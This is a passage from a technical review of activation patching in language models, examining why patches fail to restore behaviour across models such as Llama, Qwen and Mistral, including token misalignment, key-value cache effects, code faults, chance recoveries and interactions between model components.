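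$$\text{logits}_{\text{patched}} = F_l^{\text{tuned}}(h_{\text{base}}), \qquad \text{logits}_{\text{base}} = F_l^{\text{base}}(h_{\text{base}}).$$

Patching at layer $l$ leaves in place whatever fine-tuning changed above that layer, so the two agree only if the later layers still process these states as they did before fine-tuning.

Apertus and OLMo 2 also differ in how late a patch must come to restore behaviour. When Laubrock replaced all of the fine-tuned Apertus's states after layer 8 with the base model's, its sensitivity rose from −0.04 to 0.59, above the base model's 0.43. In OLMo 2, where the change builds up gradually until about layer 14, swapping the states at every position at layer 8 transferred only part of the difference, but swapping them after layer 16 raised the score from −0.50 to −0.01. A single test at layer 8 would have suggested that patching works on Apertus and largely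 fails on OLMo 2, although both recover if the patch comes late enough.

Errors can also arise in the last layers of a single version of a model. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. Yet probes could decode the correct count from the states at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy at most layers. For wrong answers, the logit lens showed that the last layers shifted probability away from the correct count. Most of this shift came from the last two layers in Qwen2.5-3B, and almost all of it came from the final MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B.

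If late layers override a count the model already has, they would also override a count restored earlier in the model. The patching results fit this. Copying in clean attention outputs restored less than 5% of the lost score at scattered places, and no attention layer stood out. Restoring the clean output of one late head in Qwen2.5-3B made the answer 10 to 15% worse.

The patches are weaker evidence than the logit lens here, because Datta and colleagues kept only prompt pairs in which the model favoured the correct count on the clean prompt. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" almost regardless of the word, so the correct count was probably 1 in most of its clean prompts. If so, the patches show what carries the model's preference for "1", which may have little to do with counting.

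### Errors in the generated text

A patch may also be unable to help after a certain point in the text that the model writes. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* compares them with this mode on and off, on 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as "no commas" or "at least 300 words". Depending on the model's size, the result changed from pass to fail or the reverse on 10 to 20% of the prompts.

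Thinking helped with planning constraints, which require the model to count or coordinate something across the whole answer, but hurt on precision constraints, where one stray character is enough to fail. The patching experiment covered 215 of these flips between pass and fail in four model sizes: 59 planning constraints that failed with thinking off, and 156 precision constraints that failed with thinking on. Each patch copied one block's output or one full state from the run that passed into the run that failed, at all prompt positions the two runs shared. The model then wrote a complete new response. The table shows the average percentage of flips restored.

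| Model | Planning: attention | Planning: MLP | Planning: full state | Precision: attention | Precision: MLP | Precision: full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 31.4 | 31.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 37.4 | 37.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 43.5 | 43.4 | 44.4 |

For 52% of the precision flips and 31% of the planning flips, at least one attention or MLP patch restored the model's behaviour. According to the study, planning flips were restored less often because success on planning constraints depends more on the reasoning the model writes, which these patches can't supply.

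The reasoning behind this explanation is sound because the patch acts only once, while the model reads the prompt. At that point, the passing run hasn't yet written any of its reasoning, so its states can't contain a tally or draft that it will produce 500 tokens later. After the patch, the model computes new states for every token it writes, and the patch can't correct an error made at that stage.

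In one example, Qwen3-4B had to write a staff evaluation form in which the letter "i" appeared fewer than six times. In its reasoning, it counted the letter only in the headings and got five, but the finished form contained 69. Patching better states in at the prompt might not have prevented this, because the miscount happened during the reasoning. Patching during the reasoning is difficult because two runs that have written different text no longer have matching positions. The same limit applies to maths problems like those behind the recovery rates of 72%, 5% and 0%, where a model can go wrong several steps into its solution.

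Answer length may also partly explain why translation into Spanish recovered so poorly in the function-vector experiment, at no more than 0.20 in any of six models. A first letter is a single token, but a Spanish word often takes several, and a patch that corrects the first token may not correct the rest. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the names of capital cities also often take several tokens and Llama recovered most of those.

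The restoration rates in the thinking-mode study have a more basic problem. The two prompts are identical except that the one with thinking off has an empty reasoning block added at the end. The patch covers only the shared positions before that block, where the states in both runs are the same apart from rounding, as they are at the earlier positions in Marín's experiment. The patch should therefore restore nothing, for either planning or precision.

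The most likely explanation for the restorations is that some failing prompts pass when the model runs them again. The models always chose the most probable token, but small rounding differences can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable, and the responses diverge from there. The study's repeat runs suggest some variation of this kind, because changing the random seed shouldn't affect text generated this way, yet it moved the gap in pass rates between the two modes by up to 0.55 percentage points, or three prompts. The failures could also have come from runs that used different software or length limits from the patched runs.

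Several results fit this explanation, because they suggest that whether a patch recovered a failure depended on the failure and very little on where the patch was applied. Attention, MLP and full-state patches had recovery rates within about one percentage point of each other, whereas Meng and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, restoring a full state recovered several times as much as restoring attention. The gap between planning and precision hardly changed with depth. When at least one patch restored a flip, more than three quarters of all attention and MLP patches restored it.

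Even the gap between the two kinds of constraint could arise without any patch. Planning failures happened in direct answers, while precision failures happened with thinking on, where the model writes a long text before its answer. A rounding difference therefore has many more chances to change the outcome in the precision cases. The study describes no rerun of the failing prompts without a patch, which would give a baseline recovery rate to subtract. Laubrock found that his models' scores differed by up to 0.10 between two kinds of graphics processor, so he compared each layer-by-layer run only with unpatched runs from the same set.

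## Could the differences come from the way the patch is applied?

Labiosa and colleagues added surface noise to GSM8K problems, such as typos, scanning errors, odd spacing and words that sound alike. They then copied clean states into the noisy run one layer at a time, with two controls. The identity patch, which restores every layer at once, gave the ceiling, and a patch of random noise gave the floor. The identity patch should succeed in almost any transformer, but in three of their five main models it failed on about a third of the test problems or more. The researchers relied on a model's layer-by-layer results only if its identity patch recovered at least 80%.

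| Model | Identity patch | Best single layers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 1 to 8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (added later) | 85% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | not reliable |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | at most 65%, unstable between runs | not reliable |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | not reliable |

### What a failed identity patch means

The ceiling should be close to 100% in every row. If an identity patch covers all prompt positions, each layer receives the same input as in the clean run, except perhaps the first, which reads the embeddings. A patch at every layer undoes the effects of the noise equally well whether they are widespread or concentrated, so a low ceiling suggests a problem with the patching procedure. Labiosa and colleagues, by contrast, warn that low ceilings limit causal conclusions when the effects of the noise spread across layers.

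Qwen's design does not prevent full recovery. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the states from a run on "What is the capital of Australia?" and inserted them into a run on "What language is spoken in France?", one layer at a time. At every one of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 24 layers, the patched model's output distribution exactly matched the one for the Australia prompt. The same happened at all 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, which has a Llama design.

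Mismatched prompt lengths are a likely cause of the low ceilings. With typos in 5% of characters, a 240-character problem has about 12 typos. A misspelt word usually splits into more tokens than the correct one, so the noisy prompt is longer than the clean one, and Labiosa and colleagues don't describe how they match positions between the two. If their code copies states by position number, the last dozen or so positions keep their noisy states, and the model processes a clean problem followed by a garbled repeat of its ending. Some models may be less affected by this than others, which could explain why the two Qwen sizes differ by 18 points even though they share a tokenizer, but nobody has tested it.

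The ceilings separate the models much as Han and colleagues' GSM8K recovery rates do. Llama is well ahead in both. Mistral and Qwen swap order, but the gap between them is too small to be meaningful in either study. The match is suggestive, although one study used typos and Mistral v0.3, while the other used reworded names and numbers and Mistral v0.2.

However, ceilings of this size can't account for the whole gap. Llama's recovery rate of 72% is about 80% of its 90% ceiling. If Qwen's failures were just as easy to undo, a ceiling of 67% would still give a recovery rate of about 53%, or 32 of 60 failures, but Han and colleagues recovered none. Measurement could therefore explain the whole gap only if their procedure worked far worse on Qwen and Mistral than the one Labiosa and colleagues used.

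### Single-layer recovery in a larger Qwen model

Qwen2.5-14B is the only Qwen model that passed the 80% test, and single-layer patches worked well on it. Recovery averaged 73.1% in the first third of its 48 layers, 71.1% in the middle third and 42.3% in the last. The best layer reached 82.1%, close to the result for the identity patch. The cause of the failed recovery in Qwen2.5-7B doesn't seem to affect the whole family.

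The random patch scored 20.5%, and the last layer, which was the worst, scored 26.2%. A patch after the last layer can directly change only the first word of the solution, because the model computes all later tokens from the noisy prompt. A different first word can still change the rest of the solution, which gives the model a second attempt at a problem it narrowly failed. That would explain why the last layer scored about as well as random noise.

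These percentages may not measure recovery. Labiosa and colleagues define recovery as the share of failures that a patch corrects, but they describe the 84 problems behind this curve only as those the model solved without typos, out of 100 attempted. If the 84 include problems that the model also solved with typos, the curve shows accuracy under the patch. The random score would then mean that noise left a fifth of the answers intact, not that it repaired a fifth of the failures. The scores for the best and worst layers correspond to 69 and 22 of the 84 problems, but the two controls' scores, 85.0% and 20.5%, do not correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 84, so the controls probably used a different sample.

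### Faults in the code

Marín documents several faults that affect the results in different ways. In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery averaged 1.13 in the middle layers, 1.01 in the late ones and 1.38 on one group of control questions. Marín traced these scores to code that expected the model's layers under a different name. The saved states did not match the layers that received them, so the patch inserted a nearly finished state at every depth. Later layers then processed a state that already contained most of the answer, which could push the score past its clean value.

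Recovery above 1 was the warning sign in this case, but it doesn't always mean the code is broken. A patch that covers only some of the states can overshoot, as Tanyel and Ayvaz saw in Pythia-410m. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives redundancy as one cause. If several components can each flip the answer alone, restoring one adds its full contribution to whatever the others supply. But Marín's patch should have given exactly 1, because the two runs differed only in their last token.

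Restoring the input to the first layer amounts to typing the correct token, so a patch there can recover the answer without supplying the computation that produces it. Marín also took recovery at the first layer as proof of a fault, but that conclusion wrongly assumes the patch must supply the computation. The experiment by Qasim and colleagues includes the first layer and recovers everything there.

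The results that Marín kept look more suspicious. LLaMA-2 13B averaged −0.01 in the middle layers and −0.05 in the late ones, and Mistral 7B averaged 0.21 and 0.16, all with standard deviations of about 0.95. A correct patch always gives 1 and one that missed the last position always gives 0, so neither could produce such wide scatter. The patch must have changed something without restoring the clean state, which means the failure to find a localised site in Mistral is not evidence about how Mistral works.

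Qwen2 1.5B had a different problem. Its tokenizer split some of the answers into several tokens, so the code read the model's state partway through an answer. The resulting ratio between the sizes of the correct and incorrect displacements was 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.025, at all four depths that Marín reports, while in the other six models the spread varied from layer to layer. Marín excluded Qwen2 from the patching experiment for this reason.

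Another fault occurred in recent versions of a widely used software library. When states were saved and patched on the same layers, the two operations could call each other repeatedly. Sometimes the program crashed, but sometimes it returned invalid numbers without warning. Simple tests can catch many such errors. For example, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks that a patched run in which nothing is replaced gives exactly the same probability as the unpatched run.

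### When the positions don't line up

The tokenizers of Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 handle numbers differently. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) explains that Llama-3 puts up to three digits in one token, while Mistral gives each digit its own. *Benford's Curse* (2025) groups Qwen2.5 with Mistral. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the number 100 is one token in Llama-3, three in Qwen and four in Mistral, which adds a token for a leading space. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Qwen2.5 also uses a separate token for the space before a number inside a sentence, but merges the space before a word into the word. Llama-3 does the same.

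These rules give the following counts for text in the middle of a sentence. The first two rewordings are the examples in *Fragile Reasoning*, and the third changes the number to a word.

| Rewording | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$5" → "5 dollars" | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
| "60%" → "60 percent" | 3 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| "100" → "one hundred" | 2 → 2 | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 |

In the first two rows, the shift is the same in all three models because the digits stay the same, so misalignment would have harmed Llama as often as the others. In the third row, only Llama keeps its positions aligned, which would favour it. The contribution of misalignment therefore depends on how many of the 336 number rewordings replaced digits with words.

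The name swaps suggest that tokenizers aren't the main cause for Qwen. Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 both extend the same OpenAI vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so they should split most English names the same way, yet patching recovered none of Qwen's failures from name swaps. Mistral v0.2 has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens and probably splits more names into pieces, so token misalignment is a more plausible cause for Mistral.

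The damage also depends on which positions the patch covers. Han and colleagues say they replaced the states at "diverging token positions", but they don't explain how they found those positions. If the code compares the two prompts by position number, changing "$5" to "5 dollars" would make nearly every later token differ from its counterpart, so the patch would copy almost the whole original problem in its original order. One token would be left over at the end, but patches at early layers should still work well.

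If the code instead matches the words and treats only the changed ones as diverging, the patch covers two or three tokens and would stop working once attention had copied their content elsewhere. The limitations section suggests a third possibility, because it describes the analysis as focused on the position of the answer token. Each of these three experiments would give a different recovery rate.

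Software often determines for the user how token positions in the two prompts are matched. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for analysing models that score other models' answers, cuts the saved states to the length of the receiving prompt and copies them by position number. This is safe only if the two prompts match up to the position being copied. Matching was easier in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) because the input was changed by adding a block of $m$ positions at the front, so the code could match each token $i$ with position $i+m$. Restoring all prompt tokens at one layer then recovered 0.786 of the lost score in one group of Gemma failures, while restoring only the answer token recovered 0.012.

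### What the model rereads while it writes

A single-layer patch leaves part of the model's memory of the prompt corrupted. To avoid recomputing the prompt for every new word, a model stores each position's keys and values in a key-value cache. Qasim and colleagues give the formulas for layer $m$ and position $i$:

$$k_i^{(m)} = R_i\,W_K^{(m)}\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_i^{(m-1)}\big), \qquad v_i^{(m)} = W_V^{(m)}\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_i^{(m-1)}\big)$$

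Here $W_K$ and $W_V$ are fixed weight matrices, and $R_i$ is a rotation that encodes the position. Each layer's cache depends only on the residual stream entering that layer. If a patch replaces the stream at all positions after layer $l$, the caches of layers $l+1$ and above are clean, but those of layers 1 to $l$ still come from the corrupted prompt.

In a model with 32 layers, a patch after layer 4 leaves 4 corrupted caches and a patch after layer 28 leaves 28. If the solution is 150 tokens long, the model reads those caches at each of the 149 steps after the first token. Turning the cache off wouldn't help, because the lower layers would recompute the same corrupted keys and values. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with and without the cache in six models and got identical text each time.

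Recovery on long answers should therefore fall with depth, wherever the error arises. Labiosa and colleagues found this decline in all three models that passed their test, and they interpret it to mean that the early layers cause the failures. But at least part of the decline would appear even if every layer contributed equally.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested how strongly a cached prompt can control an answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks, then had each original model write its answers while reading the fine-tuned model's cache of the prompt. The original models largely adopted habits such as always replying in German or refusing harmless requests. The effect tended to be stronger when more positions came from the fine-tuned cache. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly didn't transfer.

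Their experiment varied the number of positions rather than layers, and it mixed two versions of a model. In the GSM8K experiment the weights are the same in both runs, so the cached prompt matters more. The names and numbers in the question can reach the solution only through the cache, apart from what the first generated token carries forward. An early patch might therefore fix the whole solution, and a later one only its opening.

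The cache problem affects all three models, so it would favour Llama only if Llama wrote shorter solutions or referred back to the question less. Answer length can also distort the scores directly. Labiosa and colleagues first limited answers to 100 tokens and counted unfinished ones as empty. Under that limit, one of their training methods appeared to raise accuracy on noisy problems by 7.3 points, but with a longer limit it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. A patch that made a model write longer solutions would likewise look like a failure under the 100-token limit.

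Patching during generation can also go wrong because the function that inserts the clean states runs again for every new token. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* patches only during the first pass over the prompt, because otherwise its code would write the prompt's states onto each generated token and ruin the answer. If Han and colleagues used the same code for all three models, Llama's 43 recoveries make this mistake unlikely.

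### Success at any layer

Han and colleagues may have counted a failure as recovered if a patch worked at any layer. A patch with probability $p$ of succeeding by luck at each of $k$ independent layers succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.05$ and $k = 32$ this is 81%, more than Llama's actual recovery rate. With Qwen's 28 layers it is 76%.

Layers aren't independent, but the ablation results in the same study suggest how far off the formula is. Removing one attention block in Mistral rescued a failure 3.5% of the time. If the 32 blocks were independent, at least one removal would have rescued 68% of the failures, but the actual figure was 45%. Removing one MLP block in Qwen worked 7.7% of the time, which would give 89% if the blocks were independent, but the actual figure was 48%. Mistral's layers therefore behaved like about 17 independent attempts and Qwen's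 like about 8. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, that many attempts would produce recovery rates of roughly 35 to 60% by luck.

That range is approximate because some failures are easier to rescue than others, which also lowers the observed figures. Even so, a large part of Llama's 72% could be luck. Mistral's and Qwen's rates are near zero, so patches hardly ever corrected an answer by accident in those models.

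*Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) measured how often patches with the wrong contents succeed. In one test of 100 cases, clean states recovered 70%, while random states and zeros each recovered 52%. Clean states from the wrong layer recovered only 12%. The difference between clean and random states was 18 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 28. A recovery rate of about 70% can look impressive even when random contents would recover more than half of the cases.

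Choosing the best layer separately for each failure also makes a site look more important than it is. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reanalysed its patches using one common position and layer for each model. In 17 of 39 test settings, the patch raised the score more than any control at the same position. That number fell to 7 when the controls could use any position and layer. The common layer was rarely the one that had worked best in each individual setting.

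Researchers can avoid this by choosing a layer on one set of failures and testing it on another. If they must scan many layers on the same data, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of layers. For 32 layers, a 5% error rate becomes 0.16% per layer.

### Corruption and scoring

The method used to corrupt the input affects which parts of the model seem to matter. When Zhang and Nanda traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the input produced peak effects two to five times as high as replacing the key words with similar ones. A clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared when they replaced words instead.

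Zhang and Nanda also tested sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the right name into the answer. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every method they tried found all three. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Name swaps, number formats and typos may therefore involve different parts of the same model, and the recovery rate for one need not predict the rate for another.

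The results also depend on the score used to measure a patch's effect. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by replacing words, the last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. Measuring probability can also miss components that harm the answer. In the John and Mary task, corruption left the correct name with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and one head known to work against the answer went undetected as a result.

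*Weight Patching* (2026), a newer comparison, found much closer agreement between metrics. It scored its patches once by how closely an internal state matched a reference vector and once by how much the whole output distribution changed. It found nearly the same heads and neurons with both scores, so conclusions about location don't always depend on the metric.

Normalised recovery can also be unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are almost equal, because the formula then divides by a number near zero and a tiny change can look like a huge recovery. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) removes such pairs before patching Qwen2.5-7B. On one task, 229 of 256 pairs remained.

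Counting flipped answers requires a different safeguard, because a patch that badly disrupts the output can change which of two answers ranks higher. *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a flip only if the two possible answers together still have at least 30% of the probability, and it also reports a graded score.

Many studies avoid the problems of long answers by scoring only the first token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) does this even for country names that span several tokens. The first token of a worked maths solution may be "To" or "Let", so scoring it doesn't measure whether the final number will be right.

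## Is the failing computation spread over many layers?

A patch can work as intended and still leave an answer wrong if it restores only part of the computation that failed. Han and colleagues attribute the low recovery rates of Mistral and Qwen to "redundant pathways" that carry the effect of a rewording, so that no single patch can remove it. But a computation can be distributed in several senses, and some of them imply opposite predictions about patching.

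### Four meanings of "distributed"

Many parts of a model may each contribute a little to the answer, and these contributions may simply add up. If 64 blocks contribute equally to the difference between the right answer and the wrong one, restoring one block recovers 1/64 of that difference, or 1.6%, which will rarely change the answer. Marín considers this as one possible explanation for his null result.

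Several paths through the model may do the same job, so that any one of them is enough, or each may supply something the others lack, so that the model needs them all. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these two arrangements to OR and AND gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds an ADDER gate for contributions that sum. According to that study, methods that search for the components behind a behaviour often miss some because they find only some of the inputs to an OR gate.

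Information can also be spread over token positions, for example when attention copies a character's name from one token to 20 later ones. A single layer can do this, so a computation can be spread over many positions without being spread over many layers.

### Two paths with numbers

Suppose two paths, A and B, carry everything that differs between the clean and the corrupted run, and neither feeds into the other. The score is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. It is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. The three ways of combining the paths differ only in the score when one path is clean and the other is corrupted.

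| | Both corrupted | One clean | Both clean | Recovery from restoring one | Loss from corrupting one | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add | −2 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either path suffices | −2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| Model needs both paths | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Recovery is the normalised amount of model behaviour restored by copying one clean path into the corrupted run. Loss is the share of the six-point difference removed by copying one corrupted path into the clean run.

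The last column measures how far the paths depart from simple addition:

$$I = s_{\text{both clean}} - s_{\text{only A clean}} - s_{\text{only B clean}} + s_{\text{both corrupted}}$$

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of corrupting a component in the clean run equals the effect of restoring it in the corrupted run plus this interaction. Here the second path stands for the rest of the model. When either path is enough, restoring one gains 6 points and corrupting one loses 6 − 6 = 0. When the model needs both, restoring one gains 0 and corrupting one loses 0 + 6 = 6.

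GPT-2 small contains heads close to both extremes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied how it completes a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. Restoring one name-copying head raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered it by only 0.294. By contrast, restoring any one of nine heads that help detect the repeated name did very little, but all nine ranked among the 26 most important of the model's 144 heads when the researchers corrupted them instead.

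However, a negative interaction doesn't prove that two parts do the same job. Four of the heads with negative interactions looked like backups for the main name-copying heads. If they were, they should have had a larger effect once the researchers disabled the main heads, but three of the four had about the same effect as before.

### When redundancy lowers recovery

The table is a problem for the "redundant pathways" explanation. If the correct signal is redundant, restoring one path is enough, so recovery is high. Redundancy lowers recovery only if the error travels by every path and any one copy of it can spoil the answer. Patching must then restore every path, as in the last row.

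Redundant errors should also resist ablation, because removing one copy of the error leaves the others in place. But in tests by Han and colleagues, removing a single attention block rescued 45% of the Mistral failures, and removing a single MLP block rescued 48% of the Qwen failures. Some of these rescues were probably accidental, but a failure that disappears when one block is removed is unlikely to be redundant.

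*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* shows why patching and ablation can disagree even when the score is the sum of the components' contributions. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its clean and corrupted contributions, while removing it only subtracts its corrupted contribution. Suppose two components each contribute −1 in the corrupted run and +2 in the clean run, which gives the same scores of −2 and 4 as before. Patching either one raises the score to 1, which makes the answer right, but removing either one raises it only to −1, which leaves the answer wrong.

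Qwen's failures showed the opposite pattern, since ablation often rescued them and patching never did. A component would produce this pattern if it pushed towards the wrong answer equally hard in both runs. Suppose it contributes −3 each time, while the rest of the model contributes 1 in the corrupted run and 7 in the clean run. Patching replaces −3 with −3 and changes nothing, but ablation raises the corrupted score from −2 to 1, which makes the answer right even though the component didn't respond to the rewording. Han and colleagues patched full states rather than components, so this example doesn't reproduce their experiment, but it shows that ablation can fix an error without locating its source.

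### What spread over layers can explain

If the computation is spread over many layers, that could easily explain why component patches are weak, because each patch leaves the contributions of all the other blocks corrupted.

A full-state patch, by contrast, restores everything that earlier blocks have written at a position, however many blocks contributed and whether their contributions add up, duplicate each other or depend on each other. It therefore can't fail just because the computation is spread over many layers. It can still fail when the computation is spread over positions, because attention copies the error from the changed positions to others. As this happens, patches at the changed positions have less effect at later layers.

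Neither kind of spread easily explains a patch that fails at every depth. If the patch covers every changed position, it must succeed at the embeddings. After the first layer, only one attention block could have copied the error to other positions. If a patch at that point fails, the first layer alone must have passed on enough of the error to cause the failure, either while the model processed the problem or while it generated the solution. The cause would then lie in one layer rather than many.

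Han and colleagues report replacing the states at all diverging positions at every layer, one layer at a time. If they counted a case as a success when a patch at any layer worked, Qwen's result of 0 out of 60 means that patches at the earliest layers failed too. The first layer would then have to be responsible for all 60 failures, which is hard to believe, especially since single-layer patches worked well in the early layers of the larger Qwen2.5-14B. More likely, the patches missed some of the changed positions or inserted states in the wrong places.

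### How a disturbance grows through the layers

Labiosa and colleagues measured how a disturbance develops without patching anything. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all token positions, once for the clean prompt and once for the noisy one, and compared the two averages:

$$\mathrm{LRD}(l) = 1 - \cos\big(\bar{h}_{\text{clean}}^{(l)},\, \bar{h}_{\text{noisy}}^{(l)}\big)$$

Layer-wise representation divergence (LRD) is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them increases. Because it uses averages, it works even when the noise changes the number of tokens.

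Labiosa and colleagues sort their five main models into two regimes. In the spike-and-suppress regime, divergence starts large and later layers partly reduce it. In the late-accumulation regime, divergence starts small and grows towards the output. The table gives the percentage of the initial divergence that had disappeared by the last layer. They call this recovery, but it doesn't measure whether patching rescues answers.

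| Type of noise | Phi-3.5-mini | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 39.5 | 34.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Scanning errors | 60.0 | 35.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Odd spacing | 43.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Changed capitals | 47.5 | 36.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Words that sound alike | 56.5 | 51.5 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| Speech-like errors | 34.5 | 21.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

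Phi-3.5 and Gemma belong to the first regime, and Llama, Mistral and Qwen belong to the second. Those last three have almost identical profiles, including the exception for words that sound alike, so the regime can't explain why patching worked so much better on Llama than on Mistral and Qwen.

The strength of the accumulation also differs between models. Labiosa and colleagues divided the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers by that in the shallowest third. In the Qwen2.5 family, this ratio rose from 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion, and it rose for each of the six types of noise. Two Llama models showed the same trend, with ratios of 2.08 for Llama-3.2-1B and 5.29 for Llama-3-8B, though they come from different releases.

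Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were both easier to patch than Qwen2.5-7B. If accumulation made failures hard to patch, both should have been harder. Llama had the highest ratio of all and by far the highest recovery rate in the GSM8K experiment, and Qwen2.5-14B had a higher identity-patch ceiling than Qwen2.5-7B.

A single early error can cause divergence that grows across layers, because every later layer computes from a disturbed input. One early patch would then remove all of the divergence. In Phi-3.5, divergence through layer 14 was about the same for most types of noise whether or not the model went on to fail, and the gap between failures and successes was widest at layers 28 to 32. But clean patches worked best at layers 1 to 8, which suggests that the late divergence results from a problem that began much earlier.

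A model with larger divergence can fail less often. With stray characters, swapped letters and keyboard slips, divergence at the last layer was about five times as high in Llama-3-8B as in Phi-3.5. Yet Phi solved only 60 to 72% of the problems it had solved without the errors, a much lower share than Llama's.

The two regimes may also be less distinct than their names suggest. In Phi-3.5, divergence and patching success correlated at −0.88 across layers, so patches worked best where divergence was low. But they also worked best in the early layers, where a spike-and-suppress model should have high divergence. Both can be true if the spike lasts only a layer or two and divergence then rises with depth, much as it does in Llama.

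LRD also can't show whether an error is spread over positions, because it averages over them. A large change at two tokens can give the same average as a slight change at all 120, but patching two tokens would fix the error only in the first case.

### What patching one site at a time can miss

Han and colleagues changed one layer at a time and concluded that the error has several routes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) examine what such experiments can reveal about how two parts of a model work together in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* They call each part a site and describe its output with a single number, $a$ for the earlier site and $b$ for the later one.

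Suppose the later site always computes $b = a$, and both values are 1 on the original prompt. If the experimenter sets $a$ to 3, the later site recomputes $b$ as 3, but if they set $b$ to 3, $a$ stays at 1. Whatever values they try, the result lies on one of two lines, $b = a$ or $a = 1$, which Kadu and colleagues call arms.

Now take any theory of how $a$ and $b$ determine the model's score, and add the term

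$$(a - 1)(b - a).$$

This term is zero on both arms, so the old and new theories make the same prediction for every single-site patch. Their predictions differ only if the experimenter controls both sites at once. With $a$ set to 3 and $b$ held at 1, the term equals 2 × (−2) = −4.

The number of such undetectable terms grows quickly with the number of sites. Kadu and colleagues consider all theories that are polynomials of degree 3 or less, with every site depending on earlier ones in a straight-line fashion, as in the example. For $k$ sites, such a theory has $\binom{k+3}{3}$ coefficients, and single-site patches supply only $1 + 3k$ independent constraints on them. The share that remains undetermined is

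$$1 - \frac{1 + 3k}{\binom{k+3}{3}}.$$

With two sites there are 10 coefficients and 7 constraints, which leaves 30.0% of the coefficients undetermined. With five sites there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, which leaves 71.4% undetermined. For 32 sites, one for each layer of Llama-3-8B, the same formula gives 98.5%.

These figures apply only to idealised straight-line connections. Single-site patches miss only terms of degree 5 or higher if the signal instead passes through a normalisation step, and they miss no polynomial terms if it passes through a softmax, the function that attention uses to turn scores into weights.

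Real models contain all of these connections, so Kadu and colleagues also recorded internal states from pairs of attention blocks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In all 185 runs they kept, single-site patches could in principle distinguish any two theories of degree 3 or less, but the evidence from these patches was often weak. In 171 runs, the interaction term predicted from the connection had a mean square over ten times larger when both sites were patched together. In 180 runs, this advantage was greater than for 95% of randomly chosen terms.

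The researchers designed this analysis after inspecting the runs, and many runs share prompts. The analysis also measures only how visible an interaction would be if one existed.

### Measuring an interaction directly

To find out whether an interaction exists, Kadu and colleagues propose the four-point transport contrast. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the score when the earlier site has output $u$ and the later site has output $v$, and let 0 stand for a site's original output:

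$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

This quantity has the same form as the interaction in the two-path example. It is zero if changing the earlier site doesn't alter the later site's effect. An ordinary single-site experiment omits two of the four runs: the one that changes both sites, and the one that changes the earlier site while holding the later one at its original output.

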